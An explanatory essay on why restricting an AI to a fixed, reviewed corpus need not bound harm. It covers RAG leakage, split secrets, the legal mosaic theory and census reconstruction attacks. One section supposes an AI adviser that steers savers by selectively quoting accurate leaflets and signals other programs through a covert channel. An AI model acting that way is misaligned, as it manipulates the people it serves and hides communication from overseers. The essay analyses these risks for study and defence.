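# Why confining an AI to a fixed corpus may not bound the harm it can do

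## What is meant by confining an AI to a fixed corpus?

Confining an artificial intelligence (AI) system to a fixed corpus means letting it draw only on a collection of material that somebody has approved beforehand. A hospital might limit an assistant to its own treatment guidelines, and a bank might limit one to its product leaflets. One reason to do this is accuracy, since an assistant that can consult the guidelines is less likely to make up a dose. Another is safety, since it seems that an assistant can't produce anything dangerous if reviewers have read every document and found nothing dangerous.

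In the review behind this argument, someone approves each document or answer on its own, without considering what it reveals in combination with others. How much such a review can guarantee depends on what the system is then allowed to do with the approved material, and systems called "confined" differ greatly in this respect.

### Three grades of confinement

The strictest arrangement is a selection-only system, which may only return approved passages word for word. The search box on a manufacturer's support site is an example if it shows the relevant paragraph of the manual and adds nothing. "Extractive" question-answering programs are similar. They find a document and mark the text in it that answers the question. A selection-only system can vary only which passages it shows and in what order.

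A recombining system may summarise, join or reason over approved passages in new words. One example is Google's NotebookLM, which takes in a user's PDFs, web pages and recordings. According to Google's *Learn about NotebookLM*, it answers questions about them with in-line citations and can turn them into study guides or audio overviews. Google renamed it Gemini Notebook in July 2026, when Woodward (2026), in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, put its users at more than 30 million. eWeek's *NotebookLM Cheat Sheet* (2026) describes it as a tool that "works only with the files you provide". That description is fair for the documents the tool consults, but less so for its language model, a program that learned to write from a vast and general body of text long before the user uploaded anything.

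Recombining systems are usually built with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches the documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model as the basis of its answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and used a neural network to turn each chunk into a list of numbers. A second network turned the question into a list of the same length. A retriever picked the few chunks whose numbers best matched the question's, and a language model read the question and chunks together and wrote the reply.

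A RAG system has two memories. One is the index of documents, which an operator can read and replace. The other is the language model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, which nobody can read in the same way. On one standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved document contained the correct answer. An extractive system would have scored zero. Some of the correct answers may have come from clues in the documents, but some plainly came from the model. When the system wrote a quiz clue about the author of *The Sun Also Rises*, the retrieved documents influenced the start of the title but hardly affected the rest. Given the words "The Sun" and no documents, the language model alone completed the title. It had 400 million parameters, which is very few by 2026 standards.

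A corpus-trained model writes freely, but its developers trained it only on approved or filtered data, which is meant to close off that second memory. Some examples are "vintage" models, which let people chat with an imitation of the past. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931.

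Later material has proved hard to keep out. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his legislation. Levine and colleagues found that it had also learned a few facts about the Second World War and the United Nations. Such facts can enter through misdated documents and through modern introductions or footnotes in old books. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went further for a model called TypewriterLM and stripped out library ownership stamps, web addresses and editors' credits. They still describe removing all later material as challenging.

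Teaching a model to hold a conversation is another way that material from outside the corpus can get in. Levine and colleagues used present-day Claude models as judge and conversation partner when training talkie, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour. Luo and colleagues accepted a training answer only if its words came from the historical source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Even so, a modern model wrote the questions for their first thousand examples, which human reviewers then checked for leaks.

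### What a sandbox adds

Confining an AI to a corpus limits what it may draw on. This is easy to confuse with putting it in a sandbox, an environment that cuts a system off from acting on the outside world except through a few permitted channels. A sandbox can stop the system from sending email, deleting files, buying things or connecting to other machines. An operator can impose either restriction without the other.

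Gemini Notebook shows why someone might want both. The July 2026 update gives every notebook what Woodward calls a "secure cloud computer", where the product writes and runs code to analyse the user's sources. If that computer has no access to the user's other files or to the wider network, a faulty program can only do damage inside that computer.

But the system is useful only if its answers leave the sandbox. Once a reader sees an answer, they can act on it, copy it, or combine it with something they read elsewhere, and the sandbox can't control any of that. The permitted channel is therefore the one that matters for harm caused by information.

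### The argument for safety

Set out in full, the case for expecting harmless outputs from a harmless corpus has four premises:

1. Reviewers judged every item in the corpus harmless, and judged rightly.
2. The outputs contain nothing from outside the corpus.
3. A collection of harmless items is harmless.
4. Choosing, ordering and combining the items add nothing.

The conclusion follows if all four premises hold, but how fully a system meets the second depends on how it is confined. A selection-only system meets it by construction. A RAG system meets it only to the extent that its answers don't draw on the language model's own memory, and a corpus-trained model only to the extent that the filter worked. In practice, people often assume the conclusion without checking the premises. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, call it "conventional wisdom" that RAG should make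 a model safer, although An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found unsafe answers even from safe models with safe documents.

The argument is partly right, though. If a fact is absent from the corpus and can't be inferred from it, the system cannot supply that fact except by a lucky guess, however capable it is. For example, an AI museum guide that has only the museum's labels cannot give a visitor the alarm code. A general-purpose chatbot with a web connection offers no comparable assurance.

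Only one of the condition's two parts is easy to check. A word search can show that a fact is absent from the corpus, but no search can show that it can't be inferred. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, tested language models whose training text stopped at a fixed date, asking them about economic growth at later dates and giving them nothing but the date. The models could not have known the answers, but general expectations about dates and eras were enough for them to score up to 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

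That is a weak hint rather than knowledge. A clearer case comes from talkie. It was shown a short program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, written in Python, a computer language from decades after its cutoff. It wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It had some other example programs to learn from, and Levine and colleagues stress that all its successes were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Still, the decoder it wrote was nowhere in its training corpus.

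### A secret in two harmless halves

A small example refutes the third premise, that harmless items make a harmless collection, although the premise sounds like common sense.

Suppose someone has a secret of four binary digits, 1011. They toss a coin four times to get a random string of the same length, say 0110, which cryptographers call a pad. They then add the two strings digit by digit without carrying, so equal digits give 0 and different digits give 1. The result is 1101. They put the pad in one document and the result in another, and destroy the original.

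A reviewer who opens the first document sees four coin tosses, which have nothing to do with the secret. Someone computed the second document from the secret, but for each of the sixteen possible secrets there is exactly one pad that would have produced 1101, and all sixteen pads were equally likely. Reading the second document alone therefore gives the reviewer no more reason to favour 1011 than before. Anyone who has both documents can add the strings again, 0110 to 1101, and get 1011.

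Information theory gives a compact way of writing this. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty that a fair coin toss settles. Write S for the secret, A for the pad and B for the other string. H(S), the entropy of S, is the uncertainty about the secret before anyone has read anything. If all sixteen secrets are equally likely it is four bits, since four well-chosen yes-or-no questions pick out one of sixteen. I(S;A), the mutual information between S and A, is the number of bits by which reading A reduces that uncertainty. I(S;A,B) is the reduction from reading A and B together. The example then comes to this:

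I(S;A) = 0, I(S;B) = 0, I(S;A,B) = H(S).

The two strings together remove all of the uncertainty, but either one alone removes none, so the reviewer could study either document for a year and still be right to pass it. Tearing an eight-letter password into four pairs of letters would be a cruder method. Each pair alone would cut the possibilities from about 209 billion to about 309 million, and an alert reviewer might stop it.

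Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, treat the single-digit version of this sum as the standard case of what they call synergistic information, information that the parts carry together but none carries alone. At the other extreme is redundant information, where two sources repeat the same thing. Many cases fall in between. Suppose an alarm sounds only when two switches are both on, and each switch is on half the time. Knowing the state of one switch removes about 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the alarm. Knowing both removes about 0.81 bits, about 0.19 more than the two separate amounts added together.

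So the third premise holds for some collections and fails for others, and a reviewer who reads the items one at a time cannot tell which kind they have. Someone had to build the split secret on purpose, though. Ordinary documents such as leaflets and textbooks are not random pads, and how often they combine in this way is an empirical question.

A sufficient check would show that I(S;C) = 0, where C is the whole corpus. Nothing that a system computes from the corpus alone could then carry any information about the secret, whether the system quotes, summarises or reasons. This is the exact form of the museum guide's guarantee. Item-by-item review establishes only that the mutual information is zero for each document separately, which is a much weaker result.

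Checking every pair of documents would not be enough, because the same method with two pads splits a secret into three strings, any two of which reveal nothing about it. A thousand documents make 499,500 pairs and far too many larger groups to check.

Even the check on the whole corpus misses what a reader could learn by combining the corpus with outside information. Suppose the corpus contains only the string 1101, and the pad is on a public website. The corpus alone reveals nothing about the secret, but a reader who has seen the website can recover it from a single answer by the system. Whatever a reader already knows or can get elsewhere is called auxiliary information, and a guarantee about what that reader can learn must account for both this information and the corpus.

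### Misuse by a reader, misuse by the system

In the example so far, the AI follows its instructions, and the danger comes from a reader who asks it unobjectionable questions and combines the answers into something the operator would never have released. What the reader can get this way depends on what the corpus implies and what the reader already knows.

The other danger is a system that pursues a bad goal through its choice of answers, which it can do even if the corpus contains no secrets. For example, a pension adviser that may only quote approved, accurate leaflets could show savers the risks of one fund whenever they ask about it, but never show them the risks of its rival. Each quotation would pass review, yet the selection would steer savers toward the rival fund. The system could also signal to another program by choosing between two equally good passages, which security engineers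 call a covert channel.

The reader who assembles a secret exploits the third premise, about collections, while the pension adviser exploits the fourth, about choosing and ordering. The difference matters because an operator can make assembly harder by checking who the readers are or limiting how many questions they may ask, but neither measure stops the adviser from misleading an honest saver with a single well-chosen leaflet.

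## Can unclassified facts add up to a secret?

Since the 1970s, American courts have dealt with the mosaic theory, the claim that items harmless on their own can reveal something sensitive when put together. It comes up most often in disputes over the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a 1966 law that lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records and lists the grounds on which the agency may refuse. The official who handles such a request is in much the same position as someone vetting documents for an AI's corpus. Both judge whether a page is safe to release without knowing what else the reader has seen.

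### From a remark about judges to a ground for secrecy

Accounts of the theory usually start with a dispute over a former employee's writing. Victor Marchetti worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1955 to 1969 and signed an agreement not to divulge classified information. After resigning, he published a novel about a "National Intelligence Agency", sent magazines an article about his experiences as an agent, and planned a book. The government asked a court to make him submit his writing to the CIA before publication, arguing that the article contained classified information about intelligence sources, methods and operations. Marchetti replied that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred censorship in advance. Chief Judge Haynsworth (1972), in *United States v. Marchetti*, upheld the agreement. The CIA could block classified information that was not already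 public, as long as it replied within thirty days, but could not block unclassified information.

Haynsworth mentioned combinations of facts only to explain why judges should not second-guess the CIA about what to classify. The significance of one item often depends on knowing many others, he wrote, so a fact that seems trivial to an outsider may matter a great deal to someone with "a broad view of the scene". Judges don't have that view. His argument concerned secrets that officials had already classified, and it gave the government no power over unclassified facts that might add up to a secret. Later courts applied the passage more broadly.

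In *Halkin v. Helms*, 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over what they said was warrantless interception of their international messages by the National Security Agency (NSA). They needed to know whether the NSA had acquired each plaintiff's communications. The Secretary of Defense refused to answer and invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit on security grounds. He argued that even a yes or no would show what the NSA could collect and analyse. Judge Robb (1978) agreed, and called modern intelligence work "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger affairs.

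Robb also explained how a foreign organisation could make the inference. Suppose it has exchanged messages with several of the plaintiffs and knows which circuit carried each message. If it learns that the NSA acquired some plaintiffs' messages and not others', it can compare the two groups and work out which circuits the NSA was monitoring. It could learn a little from whether the NSA acquired one plaintiff's messages, but far more from the full pattern across plaintiffs.

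Someone could check that specific combination, but it is less clear whether it would have told an adversary much that was new. Part of the case concerned SHAMROCK, a programme that processed all telegrams entering or leaving the United States. The trial judge had rejected the privilege for that part because so much about SHAMROCK was already public. The government had also admitted in an earlier case that it had acquired six of one plaintiff's communications. Robb's court overruled the trial judge anyway. When the full court declined to rehear the case, Judge Bazelon objected that his colleagues had taken the government's secret affidavits at face value instead of testing them against public knowledge.

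The U.S. Supreme Court considered this question in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The case concerned a request for the names of the institutions and people who had done research for MKULTRA, a project the CIA financed between 1953 and 1966 to counter Soviet and Chinese advances in brainwashing and interrogation. The CIA had asked the 80 institutions whether it could name them. According to an earlier appeals ruling, *Sims v. Central Intelligence Agency*, 59 agreed, and the CIA withheld the names of the other 21 and of all 185 researchers.

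The CIA had declassified the information years earlier, as the Department of Justice noted in its summary of the case, so it relied instead on its director's legal duty to protect intelligence sources. The Department argued in its brief that this duty covered "apparently innocuous information" from which an observer could infer a source's identity. In *CIA v. Sims*, Chief Justice Burger accepted the argument for the institutions as well as the researchers, reasoning that an observer who knew about the project could identify the researchers from where they worked.

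This is plausible because the 185 researchers and 80 institutions averaged two or three researchers per institution, and anyone familiar with the field in the 1950s could have made a good guess at who they were. Such a person could combine the university's name with their own knowledge of its staff to identify researchers whom neither would identify alone. But the CIA had already named 59 institutions without consulting the researchers who had worked there, so if its argument was right, it had exposed many of the people it said it was protecting.

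Officials used the theory more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), civil liberties groups asked for the names of more than 700 people the government had detained on immigration charges during its investigation, along with their lawyers' names and the dates and places of arrest. The Department of Justice replied that a complete list would show al-Qaeda which of its members investigators had found, which they had missed, and how the inquiry was proceeding. A trial judge ordered the department to release the names. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that order two to one and let the department withhold everything. The majority accepted that any single name might look innocuous, but thought judges were poorly placed to dispute counterterrorism officials' predictions. Judge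 Tatel wrote in dissent that the court had "converted deference into acquiescence".

### The closed hearings of 2002

Courts have not always accepted the mosaic argument. Ten days after the September 11 attacks, the chief immigration judge, Michael Creppy, told immigration judges to close every "special interest" deportation hearing to the public, including the press and the detainee's family. Newspapers sued in Michigan and New Jersey, and the government used the mosaic argument to defend the closures in both cases.

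In New Jersey, Dale Watson, who led the FBI's counterterrorism work, made the argument. He said, for example, that details of how one person had entered the country would reveal little, but the same details for every special-interest detainee would show a terrorist group which routes had worked.

In August 2002, the Sixth Circuit ruled against the government in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*. The judges agreed that preventing terrorism was a compelling interest, and they did not deny that facts can combine. But they objected that the argument had no limit, since officials could use it to close any public hearing, including criminal trials. If a particular hearing involved sensitive evidence, the government could give its reasons and ask the judge to close that one.

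Six weeks later the Third Circuit reached the opposite result in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, by two votes to one. The courts disagreed partly about history, because the Third Circuit saw no firm tradition of open deportation hearings for the First Amendment to protect. They also disagreed about the mosaic argument. The majority conceded that Watson's fears were somewhat speculative. But it thought closing hearings one at a time would not work, because an immigration judge who sees a single case can't tell which of its facts would be revealing when combined with facts from elsewhere. The Supreme Court declined to hear the New Jersey newspapers' appeal, which left the conflict between the two courts unresolved.

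The Third Circuit was right that case-by-case decisions miss combinations of facts, for the same reason that item-by-item review does. The Sixth Circuit was also right about the consequences of closing everything to solve that problem.

### Classification by compilation

Officials who classify documents work under a narrower rule. President Obama's Executive Order 13526, of 2009, sets out how the government classifies information, and section 1.7(e) deals with compilations of items that are individually unclassified. Officials may classify a compilation if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets two conditions:

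1. The association meets the order's ordinary standards for classification, which include an official's being able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do.
2. The individual items do not otherwise reveal it.

Suppose a military unit's leave calendar and its orders for cold-weather clothing are both unclassified. A planner combines them in a table that shows roughly where and when the unit will deploy. An official may classify the table. If the leave calendar alone had already shown the place and date, the table would reveal nothing new, and classifying it would not protect anything.

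What makes this rule stricter than the mosaic argument in court is that it applies to a compilation somebody has actually made. An official can read the table, point to the relationship and explain the damage. In a FOIA case, by contrast, the other pieces are often hypothetical. The order also covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it gives officials no general power over a scrapbook that a private person makes from public sources. (When the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, it relied on a separate law about atomic energy.)

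The order was still in use in April 2026, when an FBI official cited it to a federal court in a FOIA case as the source of the power to classify and declassify records (Napier, 2026).

### Operation Mosaic

The FBI once tested the theory on material it had already released under FOIA. Its director, William Webster, described the test in a 1982 article, and the historian Ryan Shapiro quoted the account when he sued for the records in *Shapiro v DOJ* (2016). Before release, staff had removed everything the law allowed them to withhold and believed the rest was safe. The test found that "seemingly innocuous information" could be combined with records released at another time, or with what the requester personally knew, to give clues to the identity of an FBI source or the extent of an investigation. Webster added that the FBI's analysts had no way of knowing what each requester already had.

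This is the nearest thing to an experiment in the legal debate, and it supports the theory as far as it goes. But in the published account, Webster did not say how many files his staff examined, how many combinations worked or whether anyone identified an informant, and the word "clues" is vague. The FBI also had an interest in the result. Congress had strengthened FOIA in 1974, and Shapiro describes Operation Mosaic as partly a public relations effort to get the law narrowed again. In 2016, Gradecki (*Operation Mosaic*) asked the FBI for its files on the test, noting that nobody had published the results. The FBI answered that it had no responsive documents.

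Shapiro had much the same experience. He began requesting records in 2014, and the FBI identified one record about Operation Mosaic, which it had already given him. In 2018, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the FBI's searches adequate in *Shapiro v. Department of Justice*. The D.C. Circuit reversed much of that decision in December 2019. An internal FBI search slip had listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive to one of his requests, and the FBI had not adequately explained how it later concluded they were irrelevant or destroyed.

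A text search for "Operation Mosaic" had also produced five hits. Two came from a human trafficking case involving a business with "Mosaic" in its name. The FBI described the other three only as counterintelligence and organised crime information. Shapiro pointed out that those were the programmes in which Webster had thought the mosaic effect was perhaps greatest. The judges agreed that the FBI owed him a better explanation and sent the case back for one. They did not rule on whether the mosaic theory is a good reason to withhold records, so the decision neither supports nor undermines the theory or the FBI's test of it.

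### Why any fact could be the missing piece

In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, David Pozen (2005) considers the mosaic theory "essentially valid" but argues that agencies have applied it in ways that are unfalsifiable and open to abuse. Jaffer (2010) similarly writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that nobody disputes the theory as a description of the world, but that the government usually uses it to argue for something, such as withholding a document.

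The notation from the split-secret example shows why the description and the argument come apart. Write D for the document under review, S for the secret and K for everything the reader already has. An official who reads D alone is in effect checking that I(S;D) is close to zero. What matters to the reader is

I(S;D | K),

the number of bits by which D reduces the uncertainty of someone who already has K. For the string 1101 and a reader who has the pad, it is four bits, although I(S;D) is zero. The descriptive claim is only that such cases exist.

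The argument for secrecy usually has the form "there could be some K that makes D dangerous". If the government may choose K freely, this is true of every document. Suppose the secret is again 1011, and D is any four binary digits, such as 0010 from the serial number on a bus ticket. Combining 0010 with 1001 gives 1011, and any other four digits would also have a partner that gives 1011. The claim that a document might reveal a secret in combination with something else is therefore always true, so it can't be used to separate dangerous documents from safe ones.

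A mosaic claim is testable only if it specifies K, or at least what kind of thing K is and why some reader is likely to have it. Robb's reasoning about the NSA meets this requirement, since a foreign organisation would know which circuits it had used. The CIA's reasoning about researchers and their universities also meets it. The FBI's response to Shapiro's earlier research on animal rights activists did not. According to Salon's *FBI calls Ph.D. FOIA research a national security risk* (2013), the FBI said that his many requests, taken together, formed a mosaic whose release could "significantly and irreparably damage national security". Kel McClanahan, a lawyer who specialises in such cases, objected that the theory is supposed to concern information already released. If agencies may also consider what a document could reveal in combination with future information, he said, the theory covers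 all information.

### Who should judge the combination

There are still good reasons to defer to officials. They usually know more than a judge about what an adversary has collected, so they have a better idea of K. Publishing a document by mistake also can't be undone, whereas a court can later order the release of one that was wrongly withheld. And an agency may be unable to prove its case in public, since naming the other pieces of the mosaic would show readers where to look. Judges can get around this last problem by reading the evidence in private, as Robb's court did, but then the person asking for the records can't respond to it.

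But officials may have their own reasons for secrecy. Bazelon warned in *Halkin* that the privilege could become a shield for unlawful surveillance. He also pointed out that Congress had amended FOIA in 1974 so that courts could decide for themselves whether a document was properly classified. Officials also admit that overclassification is an old problem. In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024) quotes Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, as saying that the amount of classified information had grown significantly over fifty years, "whether properly or not".

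Some judges have looked for a middle way. In *Marchetti*, Judge Craven would have presumed that a classification was reasonable but let a challenger try to prove otherwise. In 2017, a judge in another of Shapiro's cases considered the search slips and processing notes that the FBI makes while answering FOIA requests. *FBI Can Withhold Sensitive FOIA Processing Records, DC District Court Rules* (Linhorst, 2017) reports that the judge let the FBI withhold these records case by case, where a savvy requester could use them to build a mosaic of protected information. Pozen also wants courts to scrutinize mosaic claims more closely, but not to reject them all.

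Reviewers still face a dilemma. If they judge documents one at a time, they will release both halves of a split secret, but if they must consider every combination, including combinations with things readers might know, they can find a reason to withhold almost any document. The workable compromise is to list the secrets worth protecting and the material a reader could realistically have, then ask how much each release would add. Reviewers will still miss secrets that nobody thought to list and outside material that nobody knew about.

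Someone who confines an AI to a corpus has an advantage over a FOIA office because they hold the entire corpus and can log every question and answer. With that log, they can see what an account holder has received, but they know no more than Webster's analysts did about what that person has read elsewhere.

### Language models as assemblers

For most of this history, assembling a mosaic took skilled people and a lot of time. That protected many releases, though nobody knew how well. By October 2023, officials had begun to worry about AI and the mosaic problem. That month, President Biden's executive order on AI addressed federal data that developers might use for training, and noted that data harmless in isolation could pose a security risk when combined with other available information. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

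Klein, a former chairman of the federal board that oversees privacy and civil liberties in intelligence work, gives the most detailed account of how a secret might be assembled. He starts with the blacked-out passages in released documents. A language model learns to predict missing words from their context, and a blacked-out passage usually has plenty of context around it. The size of the black box also indicates how long the hidden text is. A foreign agency could train a model further on leaked and stolen documents, authorised releases and published studies of American capabilities. The model might then learn writing habits that officials don't know they have, such as a tendency to use certain adjectives when describing one kind of technology.

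Klein thinks the best training material would be redacted documents paired with their full text, which the agency might have stolen or the government might have released later. The model could then check its guesses against the right answers. It could also look for patterns across a whole collection of releases, which is the mosaic problem itself. Most of its guesses might be wrong, Klein says, but human analysts could discard the bad ones and follow up the rest. This would let a small team work through far more documents than its members could read themselves.

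Klein's article argues for taking the threat seriously, but it reports no experiment and does not measure the threat. Part of his argument does not depend on how good models were in 2024, because a released document stays public and people can analyze it again with each new generation of models. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote, so every page that officials cleared with 2024 models in mind can now be analyzed with stronger ones.

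AI is speeding up the release of documents. The State Department trained models on its reviewers' past decisions and used them to largely automate the review of old diplomatic cables, covering more than 450,000 by the time of Klein's article. If the models have learned to judge cables one at a time, as FOIA analysts do, they will also clear cables that reveal a secret only in combination, and they will do so faster.

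Klein thinks drastically cutting transparency in response would be "deeply misguided." One of his more modest suggestions comes from Canada, where oversight bodies replace secret passages with a general description in square brackets. Readers learn what kind of material is missing but can't use the length of the missing passage as a clue. This doesn't help with documents already published, or with facts that are informative in combination even when nothing is redacted.

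Klein's other suggestion addresses the complaint that mosaic claims are unfalsifiable. Before releasing a document, an agency could give a capable model the proposed text, the earlier releases and whatever else an adversary probably has, and see whether it recovers the secret. The US Census Bureau had already run a comparable test, without a language model, on its own published tables. If the model succeeds, the agency can privately show a judge a specific combination of facts rather than describe a general fear. If it fails, the agency learns only that one model couldn't find the secret with the material its testers thought to supply. Klein expects such simulations to give "limited assurance at best".

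## How can private records be rebuilt from published statistics?

Working back from published statistics to the individual records behind them is called a reconstruction attack. An agency's tables are numbers, the rule behind each number is public, and anyone with a computer can work out what the numbers imply together. Courts have had to take most mosaic claims on trust because nobody could show what all the pieces revealed together, but with published statistics people can show this.

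### Four people and a few sums

Suppose a clinic has tested four people for an infection. Write d1 for the first person's result, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and so on up to d4. The clinic keeps the results secret and publishes only totals for groups:

d1 + d2 = 1
d2 + d3 = 1
d1 + d3 = 2
d1 + d2 + d3 + d4 = 3

These totals include no names, but only one set of results fits them. Two people can have a total of 2 only if both are positive, so d1 and d3 are 1. The first line then gives d2 = 0, and the last line gives d4 = 1.

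An alert reviewer would block the third total because it reveals two people's results by itself, but the remaining totals would still reveal everyone's. Four people have sixteen possible sets of results. The total for persons 1 and 2 narrows these to eight, adding the total for persons 2 and 3 narrows them to four, and adding the total for everyone leaves one. Each of those three totals would pass a review that checks them one at a time, because none reveals any person's result by itself.

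Computer scientists worked out the first systematic attacks of this kind in the late 1970s, on databases that answered questions about groups but refused if the group was too small. Suppose a payroll system won't give a total for fewer than ten people, and a colleague wants the salary of the only woman among 30 engineers. He asks for the total salary of all the engineers, then for that of the 29 men, and subtracts. In 1979, Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that an attacker can get the answer to any forbidden question by using one suitable group of middling size, which they called a general tracker. To find the size of a target group, he asks how many people are in the target group or the tracker, then how many are in the target group or outside the tracker. He adds the two answers and subtracts the number of people in the database.

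### How much blurring is enough?

An obvious defence is to make the answers slightly wrong. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how wrong the answers must be to prevent reconstruction. In *Research highlights*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines calls their result a "simple but devastating theorem".

The setting is a database that holds one secret bit for each of n people. A user can choose some of the people and ask how many of them have a 1. The database's answer may be wrong, but by at most E.

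An attacker with unlimited time can ask about every possible group, then look for any list of bits whose counts are all within E of the answers. Such a list can be wrong about at most 4E people. If it were wrong about more, then more than 2E of its errors would be of the same kind, either 1s that should be 0s or 0s that should be 1s. For the group made up of exactly the people with those errors, the list's count would differ from the true count by more than 2E. The answer for that group is within E of the true count, so it would be more than E from the list's count, and the attacker would have rejected the list. With 10,000 people and answers that are never off by more than 5, the attacker gets at least 9,980 people right.

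There are 2^10,000 groups to ask about, so nobody can carry out that attack. The theorem people usually cite concerns a realistic attacker, and it has two conditions:

1. The attacker gets answers about roughly n(log n)² groups chosen at random.
2. The error E is well below the square root of n. (Formally, E divided by √n shrinks to zero as n grows.)

Under these conditions, an attacker with ordinary computing power recovers all but a vanishing fraction of the bits, with very high probability.

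The square root arises because the errors in a random group mostly cancel, but not exactly. In the example of 10,000 people, a list of bits might be wrong about 1,000 of them, half in each direction. A random group contains about 500 of those 1,000, and the list's count for the group typically misses the true one by about 16, which is half the square root of 1,000. If the published answers are never off by more than 5, the list can fit an answer only if its count is within 10 of the true one, so each random question rules it out with a probability of about one half. There are at most 2^10,000 wrong lists, and after 20,000 questions there is practically no chance that any of the badly wrong ones is left. If the published answers could be off by as much as 100, the square root of 10,000, the same list would nearly always fit.

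The attacker can let each person's bit be any fraction between 0 and 1, have a computer find fractions that fit all the answers, and round each one to 0 or 1. Finding the fractions is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly, so he doesn't have to go through the lists one by one.

Statistics can remain useful with noise of about √n, since a survey of 10,000 people already has a chance error of around 50 in a count of 5,000. Dinur and Nissim also showed that less noise is enough to protect records from an attacker who can ask far fewer questions than there are people. But their theorem was about random groups, for which no agency publishes totals. For years it was unclear whether the tables that agencies do publish could be used to rebuild records in the same way.

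### The attack on the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tested whether private records could be rebuilt from its own published statistics. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) describe the test in full in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They all worked on it as Bureau employees or contractors.

The 2010 US census counted 308,745,538 people, and the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about them in 180 sets of tables. Most covered single census blocks, the smallest areas on the Bureau's maps, and a block can have just one resident. The Bureau was far stricter about individual records. It published only a 10% sample, with names removed and no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. It treated the two differently because it assumed that combining people's data into tables protects their privacy.

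Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 table sets, all about sex, age, race and ethnicity. Every count in a table is a sum over unknown records, like the clinic's totals, but there are about five billion of these sums. For each area, they used Gurobi, a commercial program that solves such systems of equations in whole numbers, to find a set of records that reproduced every table.

One example is a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents. One table shows four White and twelve Black residents, another shows no Hispanic residents, and others count the men and women in each age band, both overall and by race. Only one set of 16 records fits all the tables. It includes a single man aged 67 to 69, who is White. Two of the tables are enough to show this, because one counts one man in that age band and the other counts one White man in it. Anyone who knows that a 68-year-old man lives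 on the block can combine the two tables to learn the race recorded for him.

A solver can find a set of records that fits the tables but isn't the right one, so Abowd and colleagues also computed how much any two solutions for a block could differ. Two of the tables together fix the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age bands, which leaves only race and ethnicity open. In 70% of inhabited blocks, the tables allowed only one solution. For the 97 million people in those blocks, an attacker can prove from public data alone that the rebuilt records, with ages in bands, exactly match the file behind the tables. These blocks were mostly small, with about 22 residents on average, compared with about 114 in the others. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of records could differ between solutions.

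Publishing slightly more data can expose many more people. An earlier run used 32 of the 34 table sets and exactly solved blocks containing 83 million people. Adding the last two sets, both about race, exposed another 14 million.

### From records to names

The rebuilt records had no names. To add names, an attacker needs a list of people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. For each person on the list, he finds the rebuilt record with the same block, sex and age and copies its race and ethnicity onto the list. Abowd and colleagues tried this with data the Bureau had bought from four commercial providers around 2010, and then with a near-perfect list taken from the census itself. They checked the results against people's real census answers.

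They report that an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million especially exposed people, who lived in the exactly solved blocks, differed from the most common race and ethnicity there, and shared their sex and age band with nobody else in the block. That accuracy covers only the people for whom the attacker found a matching record. Even with the near-perfect list, the attacker matched only 2.418 million of the 3.364 million and was right about 2.301 million, which is 95% of the matches but 68% of the whole group. With the commercial data, the attacker matched 587,000 people and was right about 560,000.

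The missing matches are due to a protection the Bureau had already applied. Before making any tables, its staff swapped the records of some households, especially ones that stood out, with those of households elsewhere. The attack rebuilt this swapped file, not the original answers. So an attacker can be certain that the file lists a White man of 67 to 69 in the Alabama block, but not that such a man lived there, because his record might have come from elsewhere. Overall, 96.4% of records in the swapped file agreed with the originals, but only 74% did in blocks with fewer than ten residents.

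When Abowd and colleagues used the unswapped records, the near-perfect list matched everyone in the exposed group, so swapping had hidden about 946,000 people, or 28% of the group. The rest had very little protection, and the attacker would be right to trust nearly every match he made.

### Was it better than guessing?

Several researchers disputed the early versions of these results. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued in 2022 that chance could explain the matches, and the computer scientist Paul Francis argued that simple guesses based on a block's population do about as well. Krishnamurty Muralidhar, later with Josep Domingo-Ferrer, objected that many sets of records may fit the same tables, so an attacker can't know which set is the true one.

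Guessing does work well for most people. American neighbourhoods are often racially uniform, so anyone who assumes that a resident belongs to the largest group in the block will usually be right. Abowd and colleagues compared the attack with this guess, and with a random guess in proportion to the block's make-up. With the near-perfect list, the shares of matched people for whom each method gave the right race and ethnicity were:

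| Method | Everyone | The exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Records rebuilt from the tables | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Largest group in the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion | 66.3% | 20.2% |

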